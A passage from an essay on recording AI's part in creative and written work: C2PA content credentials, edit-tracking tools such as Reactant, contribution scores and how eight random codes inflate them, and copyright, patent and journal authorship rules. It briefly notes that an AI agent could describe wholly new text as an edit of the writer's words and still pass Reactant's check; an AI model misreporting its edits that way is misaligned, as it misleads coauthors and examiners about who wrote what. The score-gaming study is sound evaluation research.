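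The program then links the file to the material it came from, which C2PA calls ingredients. A "parent" is the file that someone opened and changed, a "component" is something they placed inside it, and an "input" is something they gave to an AI model. If an ingredient has its own manifest, the program should copy that into the new file, so that each version keeps the history of earlier ones.

Inputs can include prompts, reference images, settings and an image generator's seed. A manifest with all of these would have given the US Copyright Office the prompts Jason Allen withheld. It would also help a claimant in China who had to show how they generated an image. But C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal or sensitive information, and tells developers to get the prompt author's consent before including them. If the manifest is inside the file, anyone who downloads the picture may be able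 to read the prompt.

### Hashing, signing and checking

To tie the manifest to the picture, the program calculates a hash of the file, a short string that will almost certainly change if anyone alters even one pixel. It leaves out the part of the file that holds the manifest, since adding the manifest would otherwise change the hash. It also hashes each assertion and lists these hashes in a document called the claim. It then signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have.

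Anyone with suitable software can check the result. If someone has altered the picture, it will no longer match its hash, and if they have altered the action list, the list will no longer match the hash in the claim. Rewriting the claim to hide the change would make the signature invalid.

The signer also has a certificate that identifies it, which follows the established X.509 standard. C2PA (2025) says it preferred existing standards so that companies could easily add its format to their systems. A trusted time-stamp from an outside service can prove that the signature existed at a particular moment. C2PA treats a manifest without a time-stamp as invalid once the certificate expires or its issuer revokes it.

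The checking software also verifies the signatures on the manifests of earlier files. But it cannot compare an earlier picture with its hash, because the finished file does not contain that picture. An artist can therefore prove that a drawing program signed a record of some drawing, but not what she drew. A manifest may include a thumbnail of an ingredient, which would help, but she should still keep the original.

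Checking a file's Content Credentials produces a set of results rather than a single pass or fail. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* includes a sample report on a file whose signature is intact and whose contents match their hash. The report also lists two failures: the checking software does not trust the signer's certificate, and the action list starts incorrectly. A website that displayed only "signature valid" would omit these failures, which are more important.

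### A drawing that AI extended

Suppose an illustrator, Maya, draws a lighthouse in a drawing program. She has an AI tool extend the picture to the right, and it adds a harbour with boats. She then repaints one boat by hand in an image editor. The finished file could contain three manifests, one from each program. The table shows simplified versions of them next to what Maya might enter on a copyright application.

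| Step | C2PA manifests | Copyright application |
|---|---|---|
| Maya draws the lighthouse | Action: created. Source type: digital creation. Software: drawing program. Time: Monday, 10:00 | Author Created: "2D artwork" |
| AI adds the harbour | Actions: opened, edited. Source type: composite with trained algorithmic media. Software: AI tool. Parent: the drawing. Region: right-hand third | Material Excluded: "some AI generated artwork" |
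| Maya repaints a boat | Actions: opened, edited. Source type: human edits. Software: image editor. Parent: the extended picture. Region: an outline around the boat | Author Created: "modifications to AI generated artwork" |
| The finished picture | Hash of the file, signature and time-stamp | New Material Included: "2D artwork" and "modifications to AI generated artwork" |
| Who stands behind the record | The signer of each manifest, such as the maker of the program | Maya, who is the named author and certifies the application |

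The manifests show much more clearly than the application what happened, where and in what order. Someone who wanted to copy the harbour could see from them which part of the picture Maya does not claim. They could learn only that there is such a part from the phrase "some AI generated artwork". But Maya's name appears only on the application. The manifests in the table would be the same if her assistant, rather than Maya, had repainted the boat.

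Neither record shows whether Maya's repainting is creative enough for copyright. The "human edits" label depends on the tools she used, while the Copyright Office would judge the repainted boat itself. If she only darkened the hull, the label would still be correct, but she would probably have no copyright in the change.

### What the signature does and does not establish

A valid signature shows who signed the manifest and that nobody has altered the file or its record since. C2PA keeps a list of trusted certificate authorities, which issue certificates to "hardware & software signers". The signature on Maya's picture would therefore normally identify a program or its maker.

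C2PA's guiding principles limit validation to whether a manifest's assertions belong to the file and are "correctly formed, and free from tampering". Validation does not establish that the assertions are true, so a dishonest or badly designed program could label an AI-generated picture as a digital creation and still produce a valid signature.

The format also separates what people say about their own work from what software observes. C2PA attributes "created" assertions to the signer, while "gathered" assertions come from elsewhere and include information that a person types in. If Maya added a note that she had chosen the harbour's layout before the AI drew it, the signature would show that nobody had changed her note, but the signer would not be vouching for what it said.

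This rule makes sense for a software company, which cannot check Maya's intentions. But the signer does not vouch for the reasons and choices of the people involved, which are the most important things for a traceability record to include.

A program also can't record what happens outside it. If Maya copied her boat from an AI-generated picture on another screen, the image editor would still record her edits as human. Influence is hard to record even within one program. A participant in the study by Sahni and colleagues decided to add yellow boots to a picture after the AI had produced a yellow dress. The participant regarded the boots as their own decision, although the dress had inspired the colour. An action list could show that the dress came first, but not that it led to the boots.

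Version 2.4 includes an optional field for the level of human oversight. Google's implementation of this version lists three values: "fully autonomous", "prompt guided" and "human validated" (Google, 2026). The field holds only one value, so a clerk who wrote the prompt for a letter and then approved the result could record only one of these acts. From "human validated", the tenant would learn that somebody had approved the letter, but not who they were or whether they had checked the sum.

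### Adding a person's name

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has designed an optional *Identity Assertion* that lets a named actor document their relationship to a file independently of the program that produced the manifest. Others can then verify that the named actor, or someone acting on their behalf, produced the file. Maya could use it to attach her name to the lighthouse picture.

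This would only partly fill the largest gap in her manifests. The phrase "on their behalf" covers a studio whose employees did the drawing, as with a work made for hire. An identity assertion for the whole picture would not show who decided to add the harbour.

These records can compromise people's privacy. A camera's manifest can include the place where someone took a photograph. If it also includes a name and a time-stamp, anyone who downloads the picture can find out where that person was and when, which could be dangerous for a photographer at a protest. Even for Maya, a verified name would make it easy to connect all the pictures she publishes, including any she would prefer to keep separate. Staff at a public agency would face a similar problem, since an angry tenant could easily find a clerk whose name was in every letter.

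C2PA strongly encourages developers to let creators control whether a manifest includes certain information. Someone who edits a file later can remove an assertion from an earlier manifest if the new claim declares the removal, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The copyright register avoids part of the problem by accepting pen names and anonymous authors, which makes it less useful for tracing people.

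### Recording how someone wrote a text

Manifests are less practical for text because people often copy passages out of a document. C2PA has a method for hiding a manifest in plain text, but verification software has to reject the manifest if someone copies only part of the text. A paragraph pasted from a signed article into an email would lose its usable history.

Writing tools record the writing process itself. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) reviews several. Grammarly Authorship distinguishes typed, pasted and AI-assisted text within the applications it supports, and can replay the writing session. HaLLMark, a research system from 2024, links a writer's prompts to the text they adopted. It also separates editorial help, such as correcting a sentence, from the generation of new text.

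A copyright applicant must draw much the same distinction. The record can also help the writer. According to Xiao, the research on HaLLMark showed that making the AI's contributions visible helped writers reflect on how they used it and keep a sense of control and ownership. But this finding is about how writers felt, and a writer can feel in control of a text without having written much of it.

Writers may need such records sooner than they expect. Xiao cites research by Zindulka and colleagues in which, after one week, people misremembered whether ideas and text had come from AI. Their accuracy fell most when they had mixed their own work with the AI's.

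The categories in Grammarly Authorship describe how text entered the document, not where it came from. Pasted text might be a chatbot's answer, a quotation or the writer's own notes from another program, and typed text might be copied word for word from a chatbot in another window.

### Linking a request to the words it changed

Xiao built a system called Reactant for writers who let AI agents edit their documents directly. An agent may correct one sentence, rewrite another and add a citation in a single pass, and a coauthor then cannot tell which request led to which change.

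In Reactant, the writer places each request to the AI agent inside the document, next to the passage it concerns. The writer might ask the agent to shorten a paragraph or find a source. The agent carries out the requests one at a time. For each one, Reactant saves the exact wording of the request, the text before and after any change, and details of the AI model if available.

The agent must also submit a list of its changes that classifies each as an addition, a deletion or a transformation of earlier words. Comparing the two versions would not be enough to produce this list, because correcting a misspelled word leaves the same text as deleting it and independently writing a new one. The new letters derive from the writer's word only in the first case.

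Reactant checks that the list fully accounts for the difference between the two versions. Xiao notes that this makes the list consistent with the saved text but does not prove that the agent classified its changes correctly. An agent could describe a completely new sentence as a transformation of the writer's old one, and the list might still pass. This would be a serious error for copyright, because AI-generated expression would look like edited human writing.

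Xiao demonstrated the system on the introduction to his own paper. Its history contained 62 saved states:

| Origin of the saved state | Number |
|---|---|
| General editing requests | 18 |
| Proofreading requests | 8 |
| Requests to fill a placeholder | 6 |
| Citation requests | 4 |
| Planning requests | 2 |
| Changes made outside Reactant | 23 |
| Initial version | 1 |

In one example, the history traces the phrase "faster editing" to its source. Xiao first asked the agent for a paragraph on three advantages of Reactant, then for a citation, then for the original research paper instead of a demonstration paper. The phrase came from his last request, to leave out the paper's name and explain how Reactant agreed with earlier findings. A coauthor who doubted the claim could see what Xiao had asked for and what the sentence had said before.

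Three academic researchers also used Reactant for more than four months, each making at least 100 requests across at least three projects. One of them was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student, and used the history to trace it to a vague instruction that had caused the agent to change another file as well. A traceability record should make it possible to find this kind of cause.

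The evidence is still thin. The three users were colleagues Xiao's lab had invited, all experienced writers of papers, and Xiao gathered their views mainly through informal conversation. He did not compare Reactant with other tools, and he does not claim that it is easier or more efficient to use.

Xiao's list of what each record contains includes the request, its place in the document and the AI model, but not the name of the person who made the request. Two colleagues who share a document may remember who asked for what, but an agency with hundreds of staff would have to add a name to each entry to trace decisions to people.

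### A scale for describing AI's part in a text

Reactant produces a detailed history that few readers of the finished text would want to study. Xexéo proposes a short code that an author can attach to a document, section or paragraph. The code rates six aspects of the work, which he calls facets.

| Facet | What it describes | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Changes to an existing text | F0: none | F4: restructuring of the whole |
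| Generation | How the text came into being | G0: fully human | G5: a designed process with several steps |
| Evaluation | Who or what reviewed it | E0: no review | E4: review in several stages or by independent people |
| Intent | Why the author used AI | I0: none or unspecified | I4: help with ideas and argument |
| Control | Who directed the work | C0: fully human | C4: largely autonomous |
| Traceability | Whether others can reconstruct the process | T0: no record | T4: independently verifiable record |

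The first three facets make up a basic version, and authors can add the others when they need more detail. Software can also turn the codes into a written disclosure for a publisher.

The scheme's main advantage is that it separates things that a label such as "AI-generated" combines. The housing agency's letter could have a high level for generation and a low one for evaluation, so a reader would know that AI wrote it and hardly anybody checked it. The intent facet covers something that copyright registration deliberately leaves out. The novelist who used AI only to brainstorm has nothing to disclaim on her application, but under this scheme she would declare level I4. The traceability facet shows how much evidence supports the rest of the code.

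Xexéo applied the scheme to his own article and gave it F4, G4, E3, I4, C2 and T3. These ratings mean that AI helped to develop the argument and draft the text in a long conversation that he guided, that he reviewed the whole result, and that he kept full logs. The example shows how hard the levels are to apply. Earlier in the article, he gives it T2, which means that only prompts or excerpts are available. He defines E3 as human review of the entire text, but justifies the rating by saying that he reviewed the article's structure and main claims.

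If the scheme's inventor can reach two answers about his own article, other authors will probably disagree more often. Xexéo warns that too many levels can lead to inconsistency and "false precision". He presents the scheme as a proposal and calls for research on whether different people would give the same text the same code, which he has not yet tested. Authors also declare the codes themselves, so without supporting logs, a reader has no more reason to believe an E3 than a copyright disclaimer.

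### Where the records break down

A manifest is easy to lose. A website that discards a picture's metadata on upload also discards any embedded manifest, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. C2PA (2026) reports that more than 6,000 of its members and affiliates have live applications of the format, but this figure does not measure how many pictures keep their manifests.

C2PA describes two ways to find a lost manifest. The creator can add an invisible watermark to the picture, or software can calculate a fingerprint from the picture's visible features. Either can lead to a copy of the manifest if an online repository holds one, but a fingerprint also matches near duplicates. If a website has compressed the picture, the recovered manifest's hash will not match the compressed file. The manifest can then show where the picture probably came from, but can no longer prove that nobody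 has changed it.

The format is voluntary and websites can remove the manifest, so a picture without one might come from a camera or an image generator. A missing manifest is therefore as weak a sign of human work as a copyright registration without a disclaimer.

The record also has gaps when a writer works outside the recording tool. In the history of Xiao's introduction, 23 of the 62 saved states (37%) came from changes made outside Reactant, though these may have involved far less than 37% of the words. Reactant could not determine whether he had typed these changes himself, pasted them or used another AI system. Xiao designed Reactant and was using the paper to demonstrate it, so ordinary users will probably leave more gaps. If a writer starts the record late, Reactant stores everything already in the document as an initial version of unknown origin.

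A log should mark any change whose source the software did not record. Reactant labels changes made outside it as unexplained, and C2PA's checking software reports when an ingredient has no known provenance. This is much better than assuming that a human made every unrecorded change, which would reward people for using AI where their work was not recorded.

Finally, readers have to trust whoever makes the recording software. Its developers choose which actions to record and which source type to assign to each. In the Content Authenticity Initiative's development kit, they also choose which assertions to attribute to the signer. Unless they change the settings, the kit treats almost all assertions as gathered, meaning not attributed to the signer. The Initiative reminds developers that their choices should reflect what the program does, but an outsider who sees only the finished manifest has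 little means of checking whether they do.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the C2PA specifications, calls the format promising but advises against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. In a dispute over a picture, a manifest is therefore useful alongside the original files but does not adequately replace them.

The problem is worse when the organisation under scrutiny runs the recording system. If the housing agency signed its own logs, a valid signature would show the tenant that the agency had written the entry and that nobody had changed it since. An outside time-stamp could show that the entry existed before she complained, but she would still have only the agency's word that a clerk had read her letter.

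## Whether human contribution can be measured

A label such as "60% human" would be much easier to read than a signed manifest or a long edit history. Xie and colleagues proposed a way to calculate such a figure in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2026). Other researchers have since found that a few meaningless codes can move the figure by as much as half its scale. Asking people what they contributed also has problems, because they disagree about what counts and forget a good deal within a week.

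### A score built on predictability

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns it, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. A token with a one-in-two chance has a surprisal of about 0.7 nats, and one with a one-in-a-thousand chance has about 6.9. The surprisal of a whole text is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

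Xie and colleagues calculate this total twice. The first time, the model has nothing but the text. The second time, it also has what the person supplied, such as a prompt or a draft. If the person's input makes the text much easier to predict, they infer that the person supplied much of its information:

score = 1 − (surprisal of the text given the human input ÷ surprisal of the text without it)

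*Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (Amin, Lu and Yin, 2026) gives the example of a text whose surprisal for a model is 100 nats without the prompt and 40 nats with it. The score is 1 − 40/100 = 0.6, so the prompt reduces the text's surprisal by 60%. This does not mean that the person wrote 60% of the words. Someone who typed only a title may have written none of the article, but the title still makes many of its words easier to predict.

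In the score's original tests, it matched 96% of people's judgments when they compared pairs of texts, according to Amin and colleagues. It also remained reliable when users tried to inflate it by asking the model for rare words or a more human style, and it fell, as it should, when people supplied less of the article. Amin and colleagues repeated this last test on 30 news items with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta.

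| What the person supplied | Average score |
|---|---|
| A complete draft for the AI to polish | 0.85 |
| A summary with the key ideas | 0.71 |
| A title | 0.54 |
| A subject | 0.49 |

The order is sensible, but the numbers are hard to interpret. A person who only names a subject scores 0.49, although a subject is an idea and would give them no copyright in the article. Scores also vary between models, so 0.49 from one model is not equivalent to 0.49 from another. Xie and colleagues warned that contributing information is different from creativity or authorship.

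Amin and colleagues pointed out that this kind of test can't show whether the score measures information or substantive contribution, because a person who supplies a full draft gives the model more of both than a person who supplies a title. To separate the two, they needed an input that was full of information but contributed nothing of substance.

### Eight meaningless codes

They gave a model the title of a news story and asked for an article that included eight invented details. These were random strings, such as "PX-7A9-A11" and "244.6 ms", that had nothing to do with the story. They repeated this for 300 news items with seven models, each of which scored its own articles, for a total of 2,100 model-document pairs.

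Asking for the codes raised the average score by 13 to 27 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model. In the 30-item test, adding the codes to a title raised the score by 20 points, while replacing the title with a summary of the key ideas raised it by 17. A person who pasted in meaningless codes would therefore score higher on this measure than one who worked out what the article should say.

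This experiment compared different articles, so the codes might also have changed how the models wrote. To rule that out, Amin and colleagues took finished articles, added a line containing the eight codes, and scored the same text under different prompts. Including the codes in the prompt raised the average score by 32 to 51 points, and the score rose for all 2,100 pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 0.17 (mostly machine) to 0.68 (mostly human).

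They also tried prompts with the wrong codes in the right format. These raised the score too, because they made the general form of the line predictable, but prompts with the correct codes scored another 16 to 29 points higher. Much of the gain therefore came from exact copying.

The gap was even larger for articles that the models had written with the codes in them. Those by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model, averaged 0.85 when the evaluator had the full prompt and 0.15 when it had only the request without the codes. An AI provider and a teacher or auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same article without anyone cheating, because the provider may hold the full prompt, including instructions that software added, while the teacher or auditor has only what the user typed.

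The problem remains when the prompt is left out. Xie and colleagues offer a second version of the score for when the prompt is unavailable. It estimates the smallest human contribution that could explain the text, treating surprising wording as a sign of human input. Adding the eight codes raised this estimate from 0.36 to 0.68.

The researchers repeated the main experiment on 200 scientific abstracts with three of the models and got similar results. But the attack they tested is crude, and an editor would notice eight strange codes in a news story. When they asked for two rare words instead, the score rose by only about 3 points. They also did not test using one model to score another's writing.

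Ordinary documents can contain similar strings for good reasons. The housing agency's letter to its tenant includes her name, an account number and the sum she owes. If software copies these from the payment data into the prompt, they will raise the letter's score just as the invented codes did, even though no official chose any of them. The score would rise about as much if the sum were wrong.

### Why rare strings count for so much

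The score for a whole text is an average of the scores for its parts, each weighted by its share of the text's total surprisal rather than by its length or importance. Fluent AI-written prose carries about one nat of surprisal per token, according to Amin and colleagues, while a random code carries several.

In their example, the body of an article has 400 nats of surprisal and a score of 0.40. Someone adds a string of codes with 100 nats. The prompt makes the codes almost certain, so they have a score of 0.95. The body has four-fifths of the total surprisal and the codes have one-fifth:

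0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51

The codes raised the score by 11 points but added nothing to the article. The effect was so large in the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B because the eight codes accounted for about half of the surprisal in a text of roughly 200 words.

Adding codes raises the score most for texts with the least human contribution, because these start with low scores and the codes pull the average towards the codes' own score. When the researchers added codes to articles that people had drafted in full and AI had only polished, the score did not rise at all.

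Amin and colleagues advise against removing codes and numbers before calculating the score, because names, quotations and technical terms affect it in the same way, and removing codes and numbers would also delete real contributions such as a scientist's measurements. They recommend showing which passages produced the score. A reviewer could then see that half the score came from eight codes and ignore them. But the reviewer would be deciding which passages matter, a judgment the score was supposed to make unnecessary.

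### What a prompt log cannot establish

Even a score that detected meaningless codes could not show who developed the claims in a prompt if it were based only on the prompt and the finished article. Suppose two people submit identical articles with identical prompts, and the prompt sets out all the article's claims. One person developed the claims herself. The other had a chatbot produce the claims and the prompt, then pasted the prompt into a second system. The evidence is the same in both cases, so both people have to get the same score.

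Let *c* be the contribution of the person who wrote the prompt, and let the other person's contribution be 0. Call the evaluator's estimate *f*. Its errors are |*f* − *c*| for the first person and |*f* − 0| for the second. These two errors must add up to at least *c*, so at least one of them is *c*/2 or more:

worst-case error ≥ *c*/2

If the honest writer's contribution is 0.8 and the other person's is 0, but both leave the same evidence, an estimate of 0.8 is right for her and wrong by 0.8 for the other person. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 0.4, which is wrong by 0.4 for both. Amin and colleagues prove more generally that the worst-case error is at least half the range of contributions that fit the evidence. A more powerful model has the same limit, because although it may learn that most people write their own prompts, it can't determine whether this person did.

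The limit applies to the worst case and does not mean that estimates are usually wrong. A publisher who knew that nearly all its writers drafted their own prompts could estimate the average human contribution quite well, but could not use the same method to certify a particular article. Amin and colleagues also say that nobody should treat such a score as decisive evidence about an individual, such as a student accused of cheating.

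The result weakens even complete prompt logs as evidence of authorship. If Jason Allen had submitted all the prompts he withheld, the examiner could have seen how precise they were, but not whether Allen or a chatbot had written them. Li's demonstration in the Beijing case also did not establish where his inputs had come from.

A log can still record other facts. If a clerk at the housing agency submits a prompt that a chatbot wrote for her, the log can show that someone using her account submitted it, but not how much of the content was hers.

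Evidence can overcome the limit only if it would look different in the two cases. Amin and colleagues suggest authenticated interaction logs, revision histories and content credentials. For example, a dated history might show a writer developing her claims over several days before she first used AI, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that she pasted her prompt from a chatbot. The history would still have gaps wherever she worked outside the recording tool, as Xiao's did.

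Workplace rules can also limit where a prompt could have come from. If the agency's computers can reach only one AI system, and that system logs every exchange, a clerk has fewer ways to get a prompt from elsewhere, though she could still use her phone. A log that the user has edited before handing it over is weaker evidence than a complete one, because the user may have removed the exchanges in which a chatbot wrote the prompt.

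### How people judge their own contribution

The people who did the work know things that no log contains. In the image-editing study by Sahni and colleagues, each participant edited one picture by choosing all the changes and another with an AI system that suggested changes. They rated their part in the creative decisions for each picture on a seven-point scale. Fourteen of the 20 rated themselves lower when the AI made suggestions, four rated themselves higher, and two gave the same rating. The median rating was 5 without suggestions and 4 with them. The two tasks used different pictures and goals, so the suggestions may not explain the whole difference.

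People circled areas of the picture they had made with AI suggestions, using red where the creative decisions were mainly theirs, blue where they were mainly the AI's, and purple where both had contributed. Roop then showed them its record as a heat map.

Roop scored each region where the AI had suggested an edit. The score was the total number of chat messages the user had sent, suggestions they had previewed and requests they had made for similar ones, plus one point if they had rejected a suggestion and another if they had applied one. Sahni and colleagues had no evidence that some actions mattered more than others, so they weighted all actions equally. Roop then coloured the regions by rank, so two regions with almost equal scores could appear at opposite ends of the colour scale. Sahni and colleagues presented the resulting map as a summary of activity, not a measure of contribution.

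This sum left out things the participants cared about. One asked for snow at the start and accepted the result with little discussion. They thought the map understated their part, because a clear instruction that works the first time produces hardly any activity. Another felt that the map overstated their contribution to the zombies, which they had requested without any particular zombies in mind, and understated their contribution to the sky, for which they had a definite vision. They still put their overall agreement with the map at 75% or 80%. A single percentage for the whole picture would have hidden both objections, and the two errors might have cancelled out.

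Reminding people of what they had done did not always change their minds. One participant had marked some buildings as mostly the AI's work, but decided the work was more evenly shared after the record reminded them of opinions they had expressed about the buildings. The participant who had given up on correcting a road also remembered a forgotten request, but still considered the road the AI's work.

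A different formula might have matched the participants' views more closely. Some of their objections may also have arisen because the researchers described the colours to them in terms of human and AI creative effort. But no formula can match everyone's view, since two people who had made similar efforts to correct an edit drew opposite conclusions about whose work it was. Sahni and colleagues treated neither the map nor the participants' markings as the correct answer. They suggest keeping the record of events separate from the creator's explanation of what they meant. This is good advice for a provenance log, because readers could then check the events and judge the explanation for themselves.

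### What people remember after a week

People's accounts also depend on memory, which Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested with 184 participants in *The AI Memory Gap*. Each participant worked on eight practical problems, such as how to reduce plastic in the oceans. Each problem required five short ideas and a sentence about each idea. Participants wrote half of the ideas and half of the sentences, and a chatbot supplied the rest, so an idea and its sentence could both come from the participant, both from the chatbot, or one from each.

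About a week later, the researchers showed the participants the sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each sentence they remembered working on, participants said whether they had produced the idea, and then the wording, alone or with AI support. The table shows the estimated chance of a correct answer.

| Source of the idea | Source of the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
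|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

People who had put an AI's idea into their own words usually claimed the idea as their own. They identified its source correctly only 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 and did not predict whether they were right.

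Zindulka and colleagues estimated that when people could not remember the source and had to guess, they attributed 43% of ideas to AI, but 60% of sentences. People may therefore take too much credit for ideas and too little for wording. Many participants said they had looked for clues in the writing style, such as tone or grammar, which might explain some of the difference.

A copyright applicant must disclaim AI-generated text but not AI-generated ideas, so she needs to know who wrote the wording. When the idea was their own but the AI had written the sentence, people wrongly claimed the sentence about one time in five. At that rate, Faiyaz would claim one of his six or seven AI couplets as his own after a week. People also attributed to the AI 21% of the sentences they had written about an AI's idea, so an applicant might disclaim text that she owned.

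An inquiry into a bad decision would find it more useful to know where the idea came from. If an AI system suggested a new way to calculate rent arrears and an official wrote it up, the official might later sincerely say the idea was their own. The agency might then never examine the AI system.

The experiment was artificial in ways that could affect these figures. The participants had no stake in their ideas, which were about plastic waste and mostly about three words long. When they used AI, they had to paste in the chatbot's words and could delete some but not add their own. A novelist would probably remember her plot better than the participants remembered their ideas. But she may also have rewritten the AI's sentences many times, and may have to recall years later who wrote what.

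*When AI Blurs the Boundaries of Contribution* (Treuillier and Lalanne, 2026) analyzes the CoAuthor dataset, which contains records of people writing with AI suggestions. Those who relied heavily on AI tended to misjudge how much of the authorship was theirs, while lighter users were more accurate. Heavy users may differ from lighter users in other ways, so this does not prove that using AI caused the errors. Identifying the errors also required a measure of actual authorship, which the image-editing study shows people can reasonably dispute.

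The threat of punishment will do little to deter these honest mistakes, because the *Unicolors* standard excuses them, but a record made at the time could prevent them.

### Why copyright does without percentages

Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says* reported that the Copyright Office decides case by case how much human involvement is enough. The research on measurement gives the Office a good reason to avoid percentages, because the result depends on what one counts. If a person gives a model a title and publishes the article it returns, her contribution is 0% when one counts the words she wrote. It would be about 54% on the Llama-3.1-8B test, which is based on predictability, and 100% when one counts the decision to publish, which she made alone.

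Copyright depends on which expressive elements she determined, and she probably determined none. The eight codes would make no difference, because an examiner would regard them as too trivial to protect. A writer who has AI polish her draft keeps her copyright in the draft whether the result scores 0.7 or 0.9. The legal test and the score both favour human material that survives in the output, but only the legal test requires that material to be creative.

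Case-by-case judgment also has drawbacks. Applicants can't be sure of the result, two examiners may disagree, and nobody can judge a million letters that way. A score is easy to calculate and could still help an organisation compare large numbers of similar documents. The housing agency might use a sudden change in the average score to decide which letters to inspect. If it started to assess its clerks by their scores, they would soon learn to raise them by pasting in codes.

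The limit on what a transcript can prove remains even if a log avoids percentages. An examiner can compare a sketch with an AI-generated picture and see which parts of the sketch survived, but the comparison does not show who drew the sketch if an image generator could have made it. The Office ordinarily relies on the applicant's statement for that. Similarly, an entry saying that a clerk wrote the second paragraph of a letter would be clearer than "60% human", but a reader would need the same evidence of how she wrote it to check either claim.

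## Why the legal author may not be the person who decided

Even a perfect record of who wrote each word and drew each line of an AI-assisted work could omit the person whose decision mattered most, because that person may not have written or drawn anything.

### Four mismatches

Suppose Owen, who runs a local election campaign, asks an image generator for a picture of a rival candidate taking an envelope of cash, and posts the first result. Under the Copyright Office's approach, he is not the picture's author, because he supplied an idea and the system determined the rival's posture, the colour of the envelope and the light in the room. But the harm to the rival comes from Owen's idea rather than from those details. Owen also decided to publish the picture, but that decision doesn't affect who its author is.

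An editor at a drug company changes one digit in a patient leaflet, so that a dose of 10 mg becomes 70 mg. The change is too small for her to gain copyright in it, while the illustrator who redrew the leaflet's AI-generated pictures may own the copyright in her changes. If patients take too much of the drug, investigators will want to find the editor.

A housing agency might run a chatbot that tells a tenant she can skip a month's rent. The answer has no human author, and nobody at the agency read it before she did. But before she typed her question, one official had chosen the model, another had written its standing instructions, and a manager had decided that nobody needed to check its answers. The official who wrote the instructions may own the copyright in them, but not in the answers.

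A person can also be the legal author without having made the decision that led to harm. Ines arranges 60 AI-generated pictures of mushrooms into a field guide, grouping them by season and colour. If the arrangement is creative enough, she is its author, as Kris Kashtanova was of the arrangement of *Zarya of the Dawn*. She may never have checked whether the pictures were accurate, and the publisher may have decided not to have an expert do so. If a reader eats a poisonous mushroom that the guide shows as harmless, he will find Ines listed as the author in the copyright register.

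### What copyright filters out

Copyright does not cover ideas, facts or trivial changes, so it leaves out Owen's choice of subject and the editor's one-digit change. These are the two decisions an inquiry would most need to trace.

It also leaves out functional choices. An official who sets the chatbot to answer every question, instead of having it pass difficult ones to staff, has chosen a procedure. That choice could affect thousands of tenants without making the official the author of any answer.

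Omissions are even further from authorship. The manager who decided not to check the answers added nothing to them, yet that decision may best explain how the mistake reached the tenant. An investigator can learn very little about a contribution's consequences from how creative it was. And when a work has a legal author, that author may be an employer, as with works made for hire.

### Who conceived the invention

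Patent law protects some methods and practical solutions that copyright does not, so it has a different test of origin. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's current guidance, *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (November 2025), an inventor is a person who conceived the invention, whether or not they used AI. They must have had a definite, settled idea of how to solve the problem, and a broad aim or a plan for investigating it does not count. The idea must be clear enough that someone with ordinary skill could put it into practice without extensive research or experimentation.

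A chemist who has worked out a glue's ingredients, their proportions and the temperature, and then uses AI to plan the production run, has probably conceived the glue. Asking an AI system for a stronger glue is not enough, because the chemist then has only a goal.

The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that applied the test for joint inventors to people who used AI. Under that test, each person must contribute significantly to conceiving the invention or putting it into practice. The contribution must also be significant in quality compared with the whole invention and go beyond explaining what is already well known. The USPTO now applies this test only among humans, because an AI system is not a person and cannot be a joint inventor. It treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database.

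The new approach is hard to apply if the first chemist asks for a stronger glue and the system replies with a complete recipe. She has a settled idea once she has read it, but the idea did not begin with her. The USPTO accepts that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still requires a person to have conceived the invention. It does not explain how to apply that requirement when the system supplied the whole solution. For new plant varieties, it explicitly requires an inventor to have contributed to creating the plant as well as recognising that it was unique, and the same reasoning would count against treating the chemist as an inventor.

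Copyright would miss the official who devised a faulty way to calculate rent arrears. A test based on conception would identify that official, but it would not identify anyone for using the method on a particular tenant. The USPTO also generally presumes that an application names the right inventors, so the public record of who conceived an invention usually begins with the applicant's own statement.

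### Who answers for the paper

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets four conditions for authorship, which many medical journals follow. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped draft the paper or revise it critically, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the paper's accuracy or integrity.

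The committee does not accept chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. The court in *Thaler* relied instead on the text of the Copyright Act. The journals' reason is more relevant to the tenant with the wrong bill, who needs someone who can answer her questions.

The committee also expects authors to know which of their colleagues is responsible for each part of the work. But because an author must meet all four conditions, the rule can exclude someone who made a crucial decision. A statistician whose error ruined the results would not qualify as an author if she never approved the final draft.

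### Who submitted the code

Some software projects, such as the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), hold the person who submits code responsible for it, however much of it a machine wrote. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code, make sure that it complies with the project's licence and take "full responsibility for the contribution". The submitter also signs off the code, certifying that they have the right to contribute it. AI agents are not allowed to sign off code.

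When an AI assistant finds a bug, it must leave its report for a person to review and send. The report has to state what the assistant could not do, such as test its proposed fix. This is useful because a reader who sees only what someone checked may assume they checked everything.

In 2026 the project also tried labelling AI assistance, then stopped. The original rule, which Pinchart (2026) reproduces in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, required anyone who had used an advanced coding tool to add an "Assisted-by" tag naming the AI agent and model version. An earlier version of the kernel's AI page shows that the project later reduced this to "Assisted-by: LLM", short for large language model. The current page contains no instruction to add a tag.

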